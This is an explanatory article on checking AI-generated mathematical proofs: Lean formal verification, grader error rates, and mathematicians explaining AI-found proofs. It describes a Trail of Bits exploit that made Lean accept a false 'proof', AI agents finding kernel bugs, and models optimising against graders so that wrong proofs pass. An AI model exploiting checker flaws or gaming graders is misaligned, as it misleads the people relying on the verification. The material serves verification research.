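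The amount to read depends largely on what Mathlib already contains. It has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). But when Buzzard was writing, it lacked some of the definitions needed for the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, and one formal statement of the conjecture relied on more than 10,000 additional lines. To help readers who don't know Lean, Terence Tao and others opened a registry of verified results, which Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar*.

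### Axioms, kernels and the build

Someone could also add the desired theorem as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Lean's `#print axioms` command exposes this by listing every axiom a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms, which allow a proof to treat statements that imply each other as equal, to pick an element from any non-empty type, and to treat related objects as equal after grouping them.

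The security company Trail of Bits found a less obvious way to cheat, described in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026). It used a function that cuts a piece out of a text. For a one-byte piece at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. A proof that used both could conclude that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. This allowed a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed the usual check marks beside it. The kernel was not at fault, because the trick relied on a tactic that trusts compiled code. The tactic records that trust as an extra axiom, so the axiom list showed four entries instead of the expected three.

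The kernel can have bugs too. De Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents are very effective at finding vulnerabilities in Lean, including its kernel, and links to two reports on kernel bugs from August 2026. A system that tries many proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts would also keep one that exploited a bug. For this reason, the Lean Language Reference recommends the same precautions for unreviewed AI-generated proofs as for deliberately malicious ones. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being asked.

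One defence against bugs in a proof checker is to check the same proof with several programs, since independently written programs are unlikely to share a bug. Another is to prove that the checker is sound. Claude wrote a checker called con-leche under Breitner's supervision, together with a proof that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in ordinary set theory. If set theory is free of contradictions, con-leche's algorithm therefore can't accept a proof of a false statement. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still introduce an error, so Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust, producing a checker called con-ron. Trust in con-leche still depends partly on Lean's official kernel, which checked its soundness proof.

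Finally, readers have to trust the build, the process that turns source files into a complete proof. Lean files can run programs while they compile, and those programs could in theory delete files or interfere with the check. A safer method is to export the finished proof as plain data and check that separately. Building a very large proof also takes a powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

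### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function, ζ(*s*), is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when the real part of *s* is above 1, and mathematicians extend it to other complex numbers in a standard way. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The Riemann hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays close to a known estimate.

Alpöge found the proof with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the announcement's timeline, from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge recalls that he combined two ideas in a simplified setting and identified the corresponding setting for the real problem, "and then Claude began to leave me in awe". Unlike the unit distance proof, this one came from a collaboration guided by an expert. The verification could neither confirm nor contradict Alpöge's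 account of how the proof was found.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. The hardest part is proving an upper limit on certain sums over prime numbers. A zero with real part above 1/2 would push these sums past the limit, so no such zero exists. Zeros other than −2, −4, −6 and so on come in pairs, *s* and 1 − *s*, so none of them can have real part below 1/2 either. A zero with real part 0.3, for example, would require another with real part 0.7.

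The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the result of their checks in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean Focused Research Organization, which develops Lean, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the statement. It covers four questions that Buzzard published eight days before Alpöge's release.

| Question | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Is the formal statement right? | Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted | Correct |
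| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it | No errors, and the same exported proof each time |
| Does it prove that statement? | Two independent programs compared it with a separate file that imports only Mathlib | Exact match |
| Is the proof valid? | Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers examined the exported proof | Accepted |

The formal statement takes only a few lines, though it rests on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function. In words, if ζ(*s*) = 0, *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any *n* in ℕ, and *s* is not 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The "+ 1" is needed because ℕ starts at 0. The condition that *s* is not 1 is needed because ζ has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Mathlib therefore assigns one, and the condition keeps it from affecting the theorem. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler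 and Stoll, 2025) describes work on this formal statement and appeared more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted the statement to make that proof easier.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a more detailed log, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The exported proof is about 62 gigabytes. The independent checker nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and con-leche did so in just over three minutes on 64. Sutherland compiled the proof with Lean 4.33.1, which still had the flaw Trail of Bits found. But the trick that exploits this flaw would have left an extra axiom, and he found only the three standard ones. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks, including nanoda, and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they finished without errors.

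Alpöge's announcement mentioned a written version of the proof of more than 250,000 pages. He later apologised and said this was a joke that he had expected mathematicians to recognise, according to 自由時報's *黎曼猜想「25萬頁證明」竟是玩笑！Anthropic數學家道歉、澄清研究成果無誤* (2026). Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real figure is 60,000 pages. The checks covered only the Lean code, so the correction did not affect them.

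Even the Lean code was far longer than it needed to be. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, released a version of about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length. It proves the same statements, and Rubinstein reports that six kernels accepted it. The kernel had accepted the original despite its unnecessary material because it tests only whether a proof is valid. Its acceptance doesn't settle whether a proof that nobody has read counts as mathematical progress.

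### When experts have to judge the statement

The Riemann hypothesis was an easy case because Mathlib already contained its statement. In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a system of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. According to the theorem, each finite simple group either belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, called the sporadic groups.

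Buzzard found that understanding this statement requires reading about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI had written. He hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He thinks by far the strongest evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system proved it. If a faulty definition had left one of the sporadic groups off the list, the theorem would be false and a proof should be impossible. But a proof doesn't rule out a definition of a family so loose that it includes groups that don't belong, because that would make the theorem easier to prove. Someone still has to read the definitions to check for that error.

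Formal statements are harder to get right when they are about physics. Quantum Yang–Mills theory, for example, describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, and a formal proof that it is mathematically well defined needs a statement that captures the physics. The usual axioms for a quantum field theory also hold for theories in which particles never interact, so a statement that required only those axioms would be far too easy to prove. The statement also has to identify the theory as Yang–Mills theory. A kernel can't check whether it does, so people who know the physics have to read the statement and judge.

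### Formal proofs and the papers they accompany

Formalisation can expose mistakes that human readers missed. A reader may accept that a remaining case is "similar", but Lean requires a proof of it. If the published argument for that case fails, someone has to find one that works. The finished formal proof then guarantees the theorem, but not that the published argument was correct.

The same limit applies when AI writes both the paper and its Lean code. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard suspects it published before some of the formal proofs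 were finished.

A formal proof can also establish a paper's main theorem by a different argument from the one in the paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a study in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the written proof. The written proof could therefore contain an error that the Lean check would not detect, and someone would have to find it by reading.

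## How reliably people and models check written proofs

People and models checking a prose proof can accept a wrong argument or reject a correct one. Accepting an occasional wrong proof does little harm if most of the proofs are correct, but it does far more harm when a model has made hundreds of attempts and nearly all of them have failed.

### How search multiplies a grader's mistakes

In the earlier example of repeated sampling, a model with a 1% success rate made 500 attempts, and a grader that passed 5% of the failures let through about 25 wrong proofs. Even if the grader also passed all 5 correct ones, only about 17% of the proofs it accepted would be correct.

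More generally, let *p* be the share of attempts that are correct, *s* the share of correct proofs that the grader passes, and *f* the share of wrong proofs that it passes. The share of accepted proofs that are correct is then *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table shows this share for *s* = 1, where the grader passes every correct proof.

| Correct attempts, *p* | *f* = 0.1% | *f* = 1% | *f* = 5% | *f* = 38% |
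|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 3% |
| 10% | 99% | 92% | 69% | 23% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 72% |

The last column uses the rate that *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports for GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest of seven models tested as judges of university-level proofs.

The worst case is a problem the model can't solve. If *f* is 5%, 100 independent attempts have a 99.4% chance of producing at least one wrong proof that the grader passes. A harness that stops at the first accepted proof would almost always report success.

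Grading each proof twice would help a great deal if the grader's mistakes on the two readings were independent. A wrong proof would pass both readings only 0.25% of the time, and the 17% would rise to 80%. But suppose the grader always catches the errors in 95% of wrong proofs and never notices those in the other 5%. Then *f* is still 5%, but the figure stays at 17% however many times the grader rereads each proof.

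Revision makes the grader's verdict less reliable, because a model that fixes whatever the grader objects to leaves in the errors the grader missed. Training on the grader's verdicts has a stronger effect, since it makes the model more likely to produce any argument the grader accepts, including the wrong ones. The grader's error rate on ordinary proofs may therefore underestimate its error rate on proofs from a system that has optimised against it.

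Real graders repeat their mistakes across checks. If eight checks were independent, a judge that missed half of all wrong proofs would pass a given wrong proof all eight times with a probability of 1 in 256. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), human annotators found substantive errors in 7.5% of the items that had passed all eight of a model's checks. They found such errors in 30.2% of the items that had failed one check, so the checks were still informative.

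Searching through more candidate proofs can also make checking easier. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which a model judged its own proofs more accurately as the number of candidates grew, partly because larger pools tended to contain proofs it could follow more easily. The paper also cites an opposite case, in which a grader kept missing the same basic mistake in a whole family of candidates.

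### What graders accept and reject

Gonzalez and colleagues cite several 2025 studies of Olympiad proofs, including *Proof or Bluff?* and *The Open Proof Corpus*, as evidence that models often overrate proofs that merely look plausible.

In one study, five models wrote proofs for 272 university-level problems, and 48 experts graded the proofs and passed 67.7% of them. The table compares three of the judges.

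| Judge | All proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is closest to the experts' partly because its mistakes offset each other. It passed 39.6% of the wrong proofs but rejected 12.3% of the correct ones. About 82% of the proofs it passed were correct. If only 1% of the proofs in the pool had been correct and its error rates had stayed the same, about 2% of the proofs it passed would have been correct.

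"Wrong" here means that the experts scored the proof below 0.9 out of 1, so the group includes near misses as well as complete failures. The judge models are also about a year old. The study is more useful for the pattern of their mistakes, which varied by subject. In combinatorics, some judges gave scores up to 0.36 higher than the experts did. In complex analysis, some gave scores up to 0.15 lower, apparently because they penalised standard steps that an expert would accept without explanation. Two of the weaker judges also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting.

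The judges showed almost no favouritism towards models from their own family. After adjusting for the quality of the proof and the strictness of the judge, Gonzalez and colleagues estimated effects of between −0.014 and +0.033 on the same scale. These estimates don't cover a model that reviews a proof in the same session it wrote it. Liu (2026) argues in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* that such self-checking removes few errors, so the systems described there give each draft to a verifier that can't see the prover's reasoning.

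People disagree as well, especially about partial credit. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues planted errors in solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had two experts grade the 48 resulting solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *GTBench* (2026), experts who graded graduate-level proofs in graph theory had kappas of 0.48 to 0.77.

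The models that Ospanov and colleagues tested scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. With neither, the best model scored 0.53. A new research result has no marking scheme and often no reference solution, so the 0.53 figure is more relevant to research.

A judge with a reference solution can do well at the simpler task of deciding whether a proof is acceptable. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), an automated judge agreed with former Olympiad medallists on 48 of 50 proofs. It rejected two proofs that they accepted and passed none of the 12 that they considered wrong. But a judge that passed 20% of wrong proofs would still have about a 7% chance of passing none of 12, so the result doesn't show that *f* is small enough for a large search.

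Reference solutions can mislead a judge too. In the experiment on Euclid, the AI judge flagged 29 errors in Opus's proofs, and Li and colleagues found that three were false alarms. The judge had compared the proofs with a longer one by Heath and flagged them for leaving out a case about cubes that the statement didn't require.

Making a judge stricter often just replaces one kind of mistake with another. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026), three small models judged 137 attempts at research-level problems in number theory, first directly and then with AI summaries and lists of possible issues. The share of verdicts that wrongly called a prose proof correct fell from 7.1% to 4.9%. Because 83 of the 137 proofs were not fully correct, this means *f* fell from about 12% to 8%. But the share of correct proofs that the models marked down rose from 28.4% to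 35.8%, and overall agreement with the human verdicts fell slightly. Only one person reviewed each part of a submission, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be the reviewer's.

### Errors in research proofs

Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) sent each of 39 AI-written solutions to two or three specialists for *First Proof Second Batch*, part of a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems. The specialists repeatedly complained that the solutions covered routine steps meticulously but passed quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes with an appeal to "standard arguments". Some solutions cited papers that don't contain the claimed result. A reader who takes detail as a sign of care would trust these proofs too much.

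Barkallah and colleagues turned some of the referees' reports into a test for models. They kept 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, containing 24 errors in total. In a single reading, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors, and about a quarter of its objections matched nothing the referees had found. Further readings barely helped. The researchers also collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected specific mistakes. After eight readings, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini still missed roughly 40% of the known errors.

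In one of their examples, from an Olympiad problem, an early proposition shows that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later lemma uses this as if it meant that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. A reader who only vaguely remembers the proposition when reading the lemma may miss the difference.

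As a remedy, Barkallah and colleagues propose having a model rewrite the proof as separate modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary prose. A model then checks each module on its own, assuming that the results the module relies on are correct. The checker caught the mistake when the proposition's exact wording was next to the lemma. On the First Proof solutions, this method found 66% of the errors in one reading and 71% after several. Rewriting can introduce new errors, so a further step compares the new version with the original.

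### Pairing a prover with a verifier

Several systems use graders to guide a prover. In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, the 2025 study with the complex-plane proof, GPT-5 is both prover and verifier. The prover writes a proof, and the verifier either accepts it or locates a problem and explains it. If the verifier finds a problem, the prover tries again, up to a fixed number of rounds. After the verifier accepts a proof, the prover translates it into Lean, and a person confirms that the formal statement matches the original.

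The researchers reported solving five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and almost a third of 66 open conjectures about numbers. But according to a notice at the front of the paper, none of the proofs should count as correct yet, because the Lean translation and human checks were taking longer than expected. The verifier's approval took little effort to get, but the proofs still needed those slower checks.

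*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a newer system that samples 128 proofs of a problem and requests 64 checks of each. It accepts a proof only if at least 60 checks return a readable score and all of those scores are favourable. If each check had an independent 10% chance of catching a particular error, the error would get past 60 checks only about 0.2% of the time, but an error that no check can catch would always get through. A correct proof with an independent 99% chance of passing each check would pass all 60 only about 55% of the time. If no proof passes within eight rounds, the system returns the highest-ranked one anyway, so a returned proof may not have passed the checks.

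Mistakes also accumulate when a system builds new results on old ones. Liu describes Danus, a harness in which several models prove small facts and share those that a verifier accepts. In one run, Danus collected 3,157 facts, and the final theorem relied on 499 of them. If each of the 499 had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be about 61%. If each had a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that all were right would be less than 1%. Danus can delete a false fact and everything that depends on it, but only after the mistake has been found.

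This risk led Liu and colleagues to build a stricter verifier, OSVerify. One part divides a proof into pieces and proposes possible errors, and another judges whether each error is real and serious. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) explains that they chose this design because it is easier to judge one proposed error than to decide whether a whole solution is valid.

In a test on First Proof solutions, the researchers required every method to reject no more than 5% of the correct proofs. They deliberately used a weak model, GPT-OSS-120B, which as a simple judge could meet this limit only by accepting every proof. A vote of 16 judgements rejected 35.9% of the wrong proofs, and OSVerify rejected 58.0%. Extra training raised OSVerify's figure to 62.3%, which still left more than a third of the wrong proofs accepted.

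Liu also reports cases with stronger models. In one, twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, but OSVerify, running on the older GPT-5.6 Sol, found an error that affected three places. OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions survived revision. Liu helped to develop OSVerify and chose these cases, so they don't show how often it misses errors or raises false alarms. Still, the first case shows that several leading models can miss the same error over a dozen rounds of checks.

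### Whether a weaker model can use the reasoning

People may increasingly rely on weaker, trusted models to check the work of stronger ones. For that, the weaker model must be able to follow the stronger one's reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tested this with more than 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open models.

They took only traces that ended in a correct answer, cut each one off at many points, and recorded whether a small model could finish the problem when given the part before each cut. In the earlier puzzle about 120 animals with 328 legs, for example, a small model might fail on its own but succeed once it had the two equations. A trace's transfer score is the small model's average accuracy across the cuts.

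The paper reports that more accurate models tended to have lower transfer scores, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th of 12 for transfer. But Kimi-K2-Thinking was third for accuracy and first for transfer, and Magistral-Small was seventh for accuracy and last for transfer. The paper's overall rankings for accuracy and transfer have a correlation of only about −0.17, which is too weak to establish a trend from 12 models. A more accurate model can clearly be less legible, but the study doesn't show that better models must be harder to follow.

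Because checking a solution is different from finishing one, the researchers also had small models judge whether traces were correct. On mathematics problems, traces from models with high transfer scores led to fewer false alarms (a correlation of about 0.9). On science questions, this link disappeared once they accounted for length, perhaps because the small models didn't know enough to check the facts.

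Natural errors were harder to catch than planted ones. For traces from GPT-OSS-120B, one small judge's F1 score was 0.83 on errors the researchers had inserted and 0.47 on errors the model had made itself. The natural errors came from problems that most of the models had failed, which may explain part of the drop. The drop is still a reason to suspect that tests with planted errors, like the one by Ospanov and colleagues, overstate how well graders find errors. These results concern traces and small models, so they are weak evidence about how easily a mathematician can read a finished proof.

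### What makes a proof expensive to check

Human checking takes a lot of time. The experts in Gonzalez and colleagues' study spent more than 1,000 hours on about 1,360 proofs, or roughly 45 minutes per proof, usually split between two graders. About 30 referees met for two days to check the 39 First Proof solutions, each at most 12 pages long. The Ramanujan Challenge received 4,802 pages of prose proofs. These totals don't separate the effects of length, calculation and unfamiliar material, but other evidence suggests how each might affect checking.

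Length matters most when distant parts of the argument depend on each other, as in the example about signs, and less when a proof consists of short parts with clear statements. Extra text can even help. Longer traces tended to have higher transfer scores in the study by Roytburg and colleagues. Liu lists overly compressed steps and unusual notation among the reasons that papers from Danus are hard to read.

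When a proof has many cases, a reader has to check each one and also confirm that none are missing. The second check can be harder, because nothing on the page shows where a case was left out.

Citations can make a proof harder to check because the reader may have to consult another document. In one of Liu's examples, a proof needed a theorem from a copyrighted book. The system's rules required it to quote every cited theorem in full, so it cited a freely available survey instead. The survey's version of the theorem lacked the part the proof needed. A reader could discover this only by looking up the survey and comparing the two statements, and a reader who already knew the theorem might not bother.

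Long calculations are tiring to read, but software can often check them. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n^2) Steps* (2026), a proof found with AI, used a computer to repeat the finite algebra exactly. The paper treated agreement between AI reviewers only as a reason to investigate further, and still asked for a human audit. In the Ramanujan Challenge, 52% of prose proofs accompanied by symbolic algebra were correct, compared with 6% of submissions whose code only tested numerical values. Stronger participants may have chosen better tools, but a numerical test is also weaker evidence, because a formula can agree with the true value to many digits without being exact.

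Short arguments are quicker to read but easier to accept too soon, as with the wrong solutions in ProofRank that skipped the difficult part. For example, this argument about a chessboard is elegant but wrong: "This board has equal numbers of black and white squares, and every domino covers one of each, so dominoes can cover the board." If we remove the two squares next to a corner and two squares of the corner's own colour from elsewhere, the numbers are still equal, but no domino can cover the corner.

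Readers have to do this work even when the proof turns out to be worthless. The scoring for First Proof's third batch, released in October 2026, took this into account. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), wrong solutions could receive negative scores, while blank submissions and acknowledged partial results received zero for correctness. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that one system, Siege, declined to submit answers to five of the ten problems.

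In *The Shape of Math To Come* (2025), the mathematician Alex Kontorovich imagines a much better system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them completely correct. If only 1% of attempts were correct, a grader that passed every correct proof could reach that reliability only by passing no more than about one in 10,000 wrong proofs. Kontorovich contrasts his imagined system with one that writes ten papers a year, each with a formally verified proof. He says he could trust those ten completely if he had learned to read their formal statements, whereas someone would still have to find the one wrong paper in each day's 100.

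## Explaining a proof after it has been found

A proof can pass every check and still leave mathematicians unable to say why the theorem is true, which steps contain the new idea, or whether the method would work elsewhere. They normally expect the author to explain these things. In *This is normal bad work*, Huiberts (2026) argues that anyone who proves a theorem must at least explain which steps needed new ideas and which were already well known. She accuses OpenAI of failing to do this in its October release, which split 372 results across more than 700 PDFs. Other mathematicians supplied the explanation for one of those results within weeks.

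### How the Landau–Siegel proof works

Let *d* be a whole number that isn't a perfect square, such as 2. A prime *p* gets the sign +1 if some square leaves the same remainder as *d* when divided by *p*, and −1 if none does. For *d* = 2, the prime 7 gets +1 because 3² = 9 leaves remainder 2, and the prime 5 gets −1 because squares leave only the remainders 0, 1 and 4 when divided by 5. A few primes, such as those that divide *d*, need separate treatment. In the long run, half of all primes get each sign.

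A function called an L-function encodes these signs, much as the zeta function encodes the primes. A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number just below 1 at which such a function equals zero. It would force almost all the primes over a very long range to have the sign −1. OpenAI's theorem rules this out by showing that every real zero below 1 is at least *c*/log *q* away from 1, where *q* measures the size of *d* and *c* is a fixed positive number.

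The nine-page proof, dated 1 October 2026, uses a pattern in numbers of the form *a* + *b*√*d*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. If *p* has the sign −1, raising such a number to the power *p* gives *a* − *b*√*d* plus a multiple of *p*. For example, 3 has the sign −1 when *d* = 2, and (1 + √2)³ = 7 + 5√2, which equals (1 − √2) + 3(2 + 2√2).

If nearly all primes had the sign −1, this pattern could be used to build a whole number that all of them divide many times over. A nonzero whole number can't be smaller than a number that divides it. So if the construction also keeps the number small, the assumption about the primes must be false.

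OpenAI gets its number from a determinant, a single value calculated from a square table. The table here has N⁴ rows for some large N, and much of the work is choosing rows that make the determinant nonzero. The proof also uses √2 alongside √*d*. Each number then has four whole-number coordinates, but the table uses powers of only three quantities, and this mismatch keeps the determinant small enough.

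### What the later versions changed

The first explanation of the proof, *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* (Banks, 2026), is longer than the original. It takes 19 pages to write out every step of an argument that Banks calls terse. Claude helped him produce a report on the manuscript and an expanded draft, which he then checked and rewrote line by line. Banks claims no originality for the ideas, but he replaced an argument by contradiction with a direct one and so obtained a value of 0.003 for *c*.

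*A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros* (Kerr, 2026) removes the determinant. It relies on the pigeonhole principle: if 1,000 letters go into 900 pigeonholes, at least two letters must share one. Here the letters are polynomials with limited coefficients, and the pigeonholes are lists of remainders. Kerr evaluates each polynomial at N⁴ points and lists the remainders on division by P, a large product of powers of primes with the sign −1. The pattern above restricts which lists can occur. If nearly all primes had the sign −1, there would be more polynomials than possible lists, so two polynomials would share a list.

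Subtracting one of these polynomials from the other gives a new polynomial whose values are all multiples of P. They are also at most half the size of P, so they must all be zero. But a theorem that David Masser published in 1981 implies that a polynomial with so many zeros in this arrangement must have at least twice the maximum possible degree of Kerr's polynomial. This contradiction finishes the proof. The text is short partly because it uses Masser's theorem where OpenAI's manuscript has its own argument, so a reader who wants every detail has to look up another paper.

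Ben Green of the University of Oxford found another version in conversation with OpenAI's Astra model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Terence Tao, who published a sketch of the argument on 19 October, called Green's version particularly elegant. Jacob Pescador, Kevin Barreto and Roelof van Dijk then modified it further with help from Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Barreto, an undergraduate at the University of Cambridge, got the proof down to three pages. He said he had been aiming for more elementary tools and the proof got shorter as a result.

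Guo (2026) combines several of these ideas in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros*, taking the counting from Kerr and a way of rewriting the polynomials from Green. Guo keeps track of the polynomials' derivatives as well as their values, and no longer needs √2. The part of the argument about zeros also avoids complex numbers. The pattern in *p*th powers is the only one of OpenAI's listed main ingredients that remains, which suggests that it is the essential idea.

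Guo's version also makes the reason for the theorem easier to see. If each prime *p* has weight (log *p*)/*p*, the primes up to *x* have a total weight of about log *x*. Guo proves that those with sign −1 have a total weight of at most (11/20) log *x* + (29/60) log *q* + 6, whether or not the L-function has a zero near 1. When *x* is a high power of *q* and *q* is large, this bound is about 55% of the total. A Landau–Siegel zero would require the primes with sign −1 to have nearly all of the weight, so there can't be one.

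The inequalities in the other versions imply corresponding limits of about 81% for Banks and 97.5% for Kerr. Green's version lowers the limit to 50%, as does an estimate that Guo attributes to Barreto. No lower limit is possible, because half the primes have the sign −1. Kerr's version is conceptually simple but gives the weakest limit of the four. That limit is still enough, because any limit below 100% excludes the zeros. The best version to read therefore depends on whether the reader wants the idea or the strongest conclusion.

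*An experimental AI-math challenge* (Tao, 2026) proposed a common test of the strength of these arguments. Mathematicians since Gauss have known nine values of *d*, the largest being 163, for which the number system built from √−*d* has unique factorisation. A large tenth value would produce a Landau–Siegel zero whose distance from 1 is of the order of 1/√*d*. Each proof that excludes such zeros should therefore limit how large a tenth value could be. Kurt Heegner showed in 1952 that there is no tenth value, so the test only compares methods.

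An earlier approach limited *d* to *e*⁵⁵, or about 8 × 10²³. If the distance were exactly 1/√*d*, Guo's gap of 1/(100 log *q*) would limit *d* to about 2 million. Tao thinks such calculations are tedious for people and well suited to AI.

### Reading with a model's help

Kerr told Quanta Magazine, "I generally won't read AI papers directly." He first asks an AI to explain the new ideas, then tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with questions when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. A model may explain a step wrongly, but a reader who reconstructs the argument instead of stopping at the explanation has a good chance of noticing.

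None of this work was needed to establish the theorem if OpenAI's other October results were correct. One of them, the generalised quasi-Riemann hypothesis, excludes every zero with a real part above 7/8, so any real zero would be at least 1/8 away from 1. Guo points out that this is stronger than the gap of 1/(100 log *q*). Banks considered outside scrutiny essential and was partly motivated by the need for independent confirmation. But that alone wouldn't explain why mathematicians kept producing new versions after the first careful check.

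The explanations also seem to have been useful for further research. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026), which extends the subject from the rational numbers to other number fields, cites Banks, Green and Kerr as well as OpenAI. Andrew Granville of the University of Montreal, who had spent decades trying to prove that Landau-Siegel zeros don't exist, told Quanta Magazine that seeing the proof was "quite emotional".

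### The slower reception of the Navier–Stokes proof

Two weeks after OpenAI released its September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, James Maynard of the University of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it, NPR reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the 166-page manuscript was "not written for humans". The mathematicians NPR spoke to believed the proof was technically correct. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean code follows a different argument from the manuscript, which limits how much the code can help readers understand the manuscript.

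In November, Tao could describe the strategy of another AI-assisted proof about the same equations, by Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, for fluids with no external force acting on them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) explains that the proof first uses numerical methods to build an approximate solution that repeats its own shape at smaller and smaller scales, then uses rigorous estimates to turn it into an exact solution. Tao says this was one of the routes experts expected to work, which must have made the strategy easier to recognise. He adds that the paper still needs work before it is a properly written proof.

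Tao ranked three new results by how well people had digested them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, came first because it had a human-readable version. The Navier–Stokes proof came second, and the Riemann hypothesis proof, which then existed only as Lean code, came last. All three involved heavy use of AI and had Lean proofs, so the ranking depended on the state of the written explanation.

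Length probably explains much of the contrast between OpenAI's two proofs. One person can study the nine pages of the Landau–Siegel proof in a few days, and that proof combined an unusual idea with classical tools. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the Navier–Stokes proof, because Maynard and Gómez-Serrano spoke about it after two weeks, while Quanta Magazine described the Landau–Siegel simplifications after five.

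### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

Some critics think that a result nobody understands is not a proof. In *After Math*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) distinguish two notions of proof. In the logical sense, a proof is a valid deduction that a mechanical procedure can check even if nobody understands it. In the intelligible sense, a proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share with other experts and use to make further progress. De Toffoli and Duede argue that a genuine proof is a proof in both senses.

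De Toffoli and Duede say the two notions used to go together because nobody could write a very complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas that made the theorem true. With AI, they say, this is no longer guaranteed. They accept that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes is an important contribution and makes the result certain, but they say OpenAI has given mathematicians an answer, while the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize for the problem, wanted a solution that would also bring understanding. They published this four days after the announcement, when hardly anyone had had time to study the manuscript.

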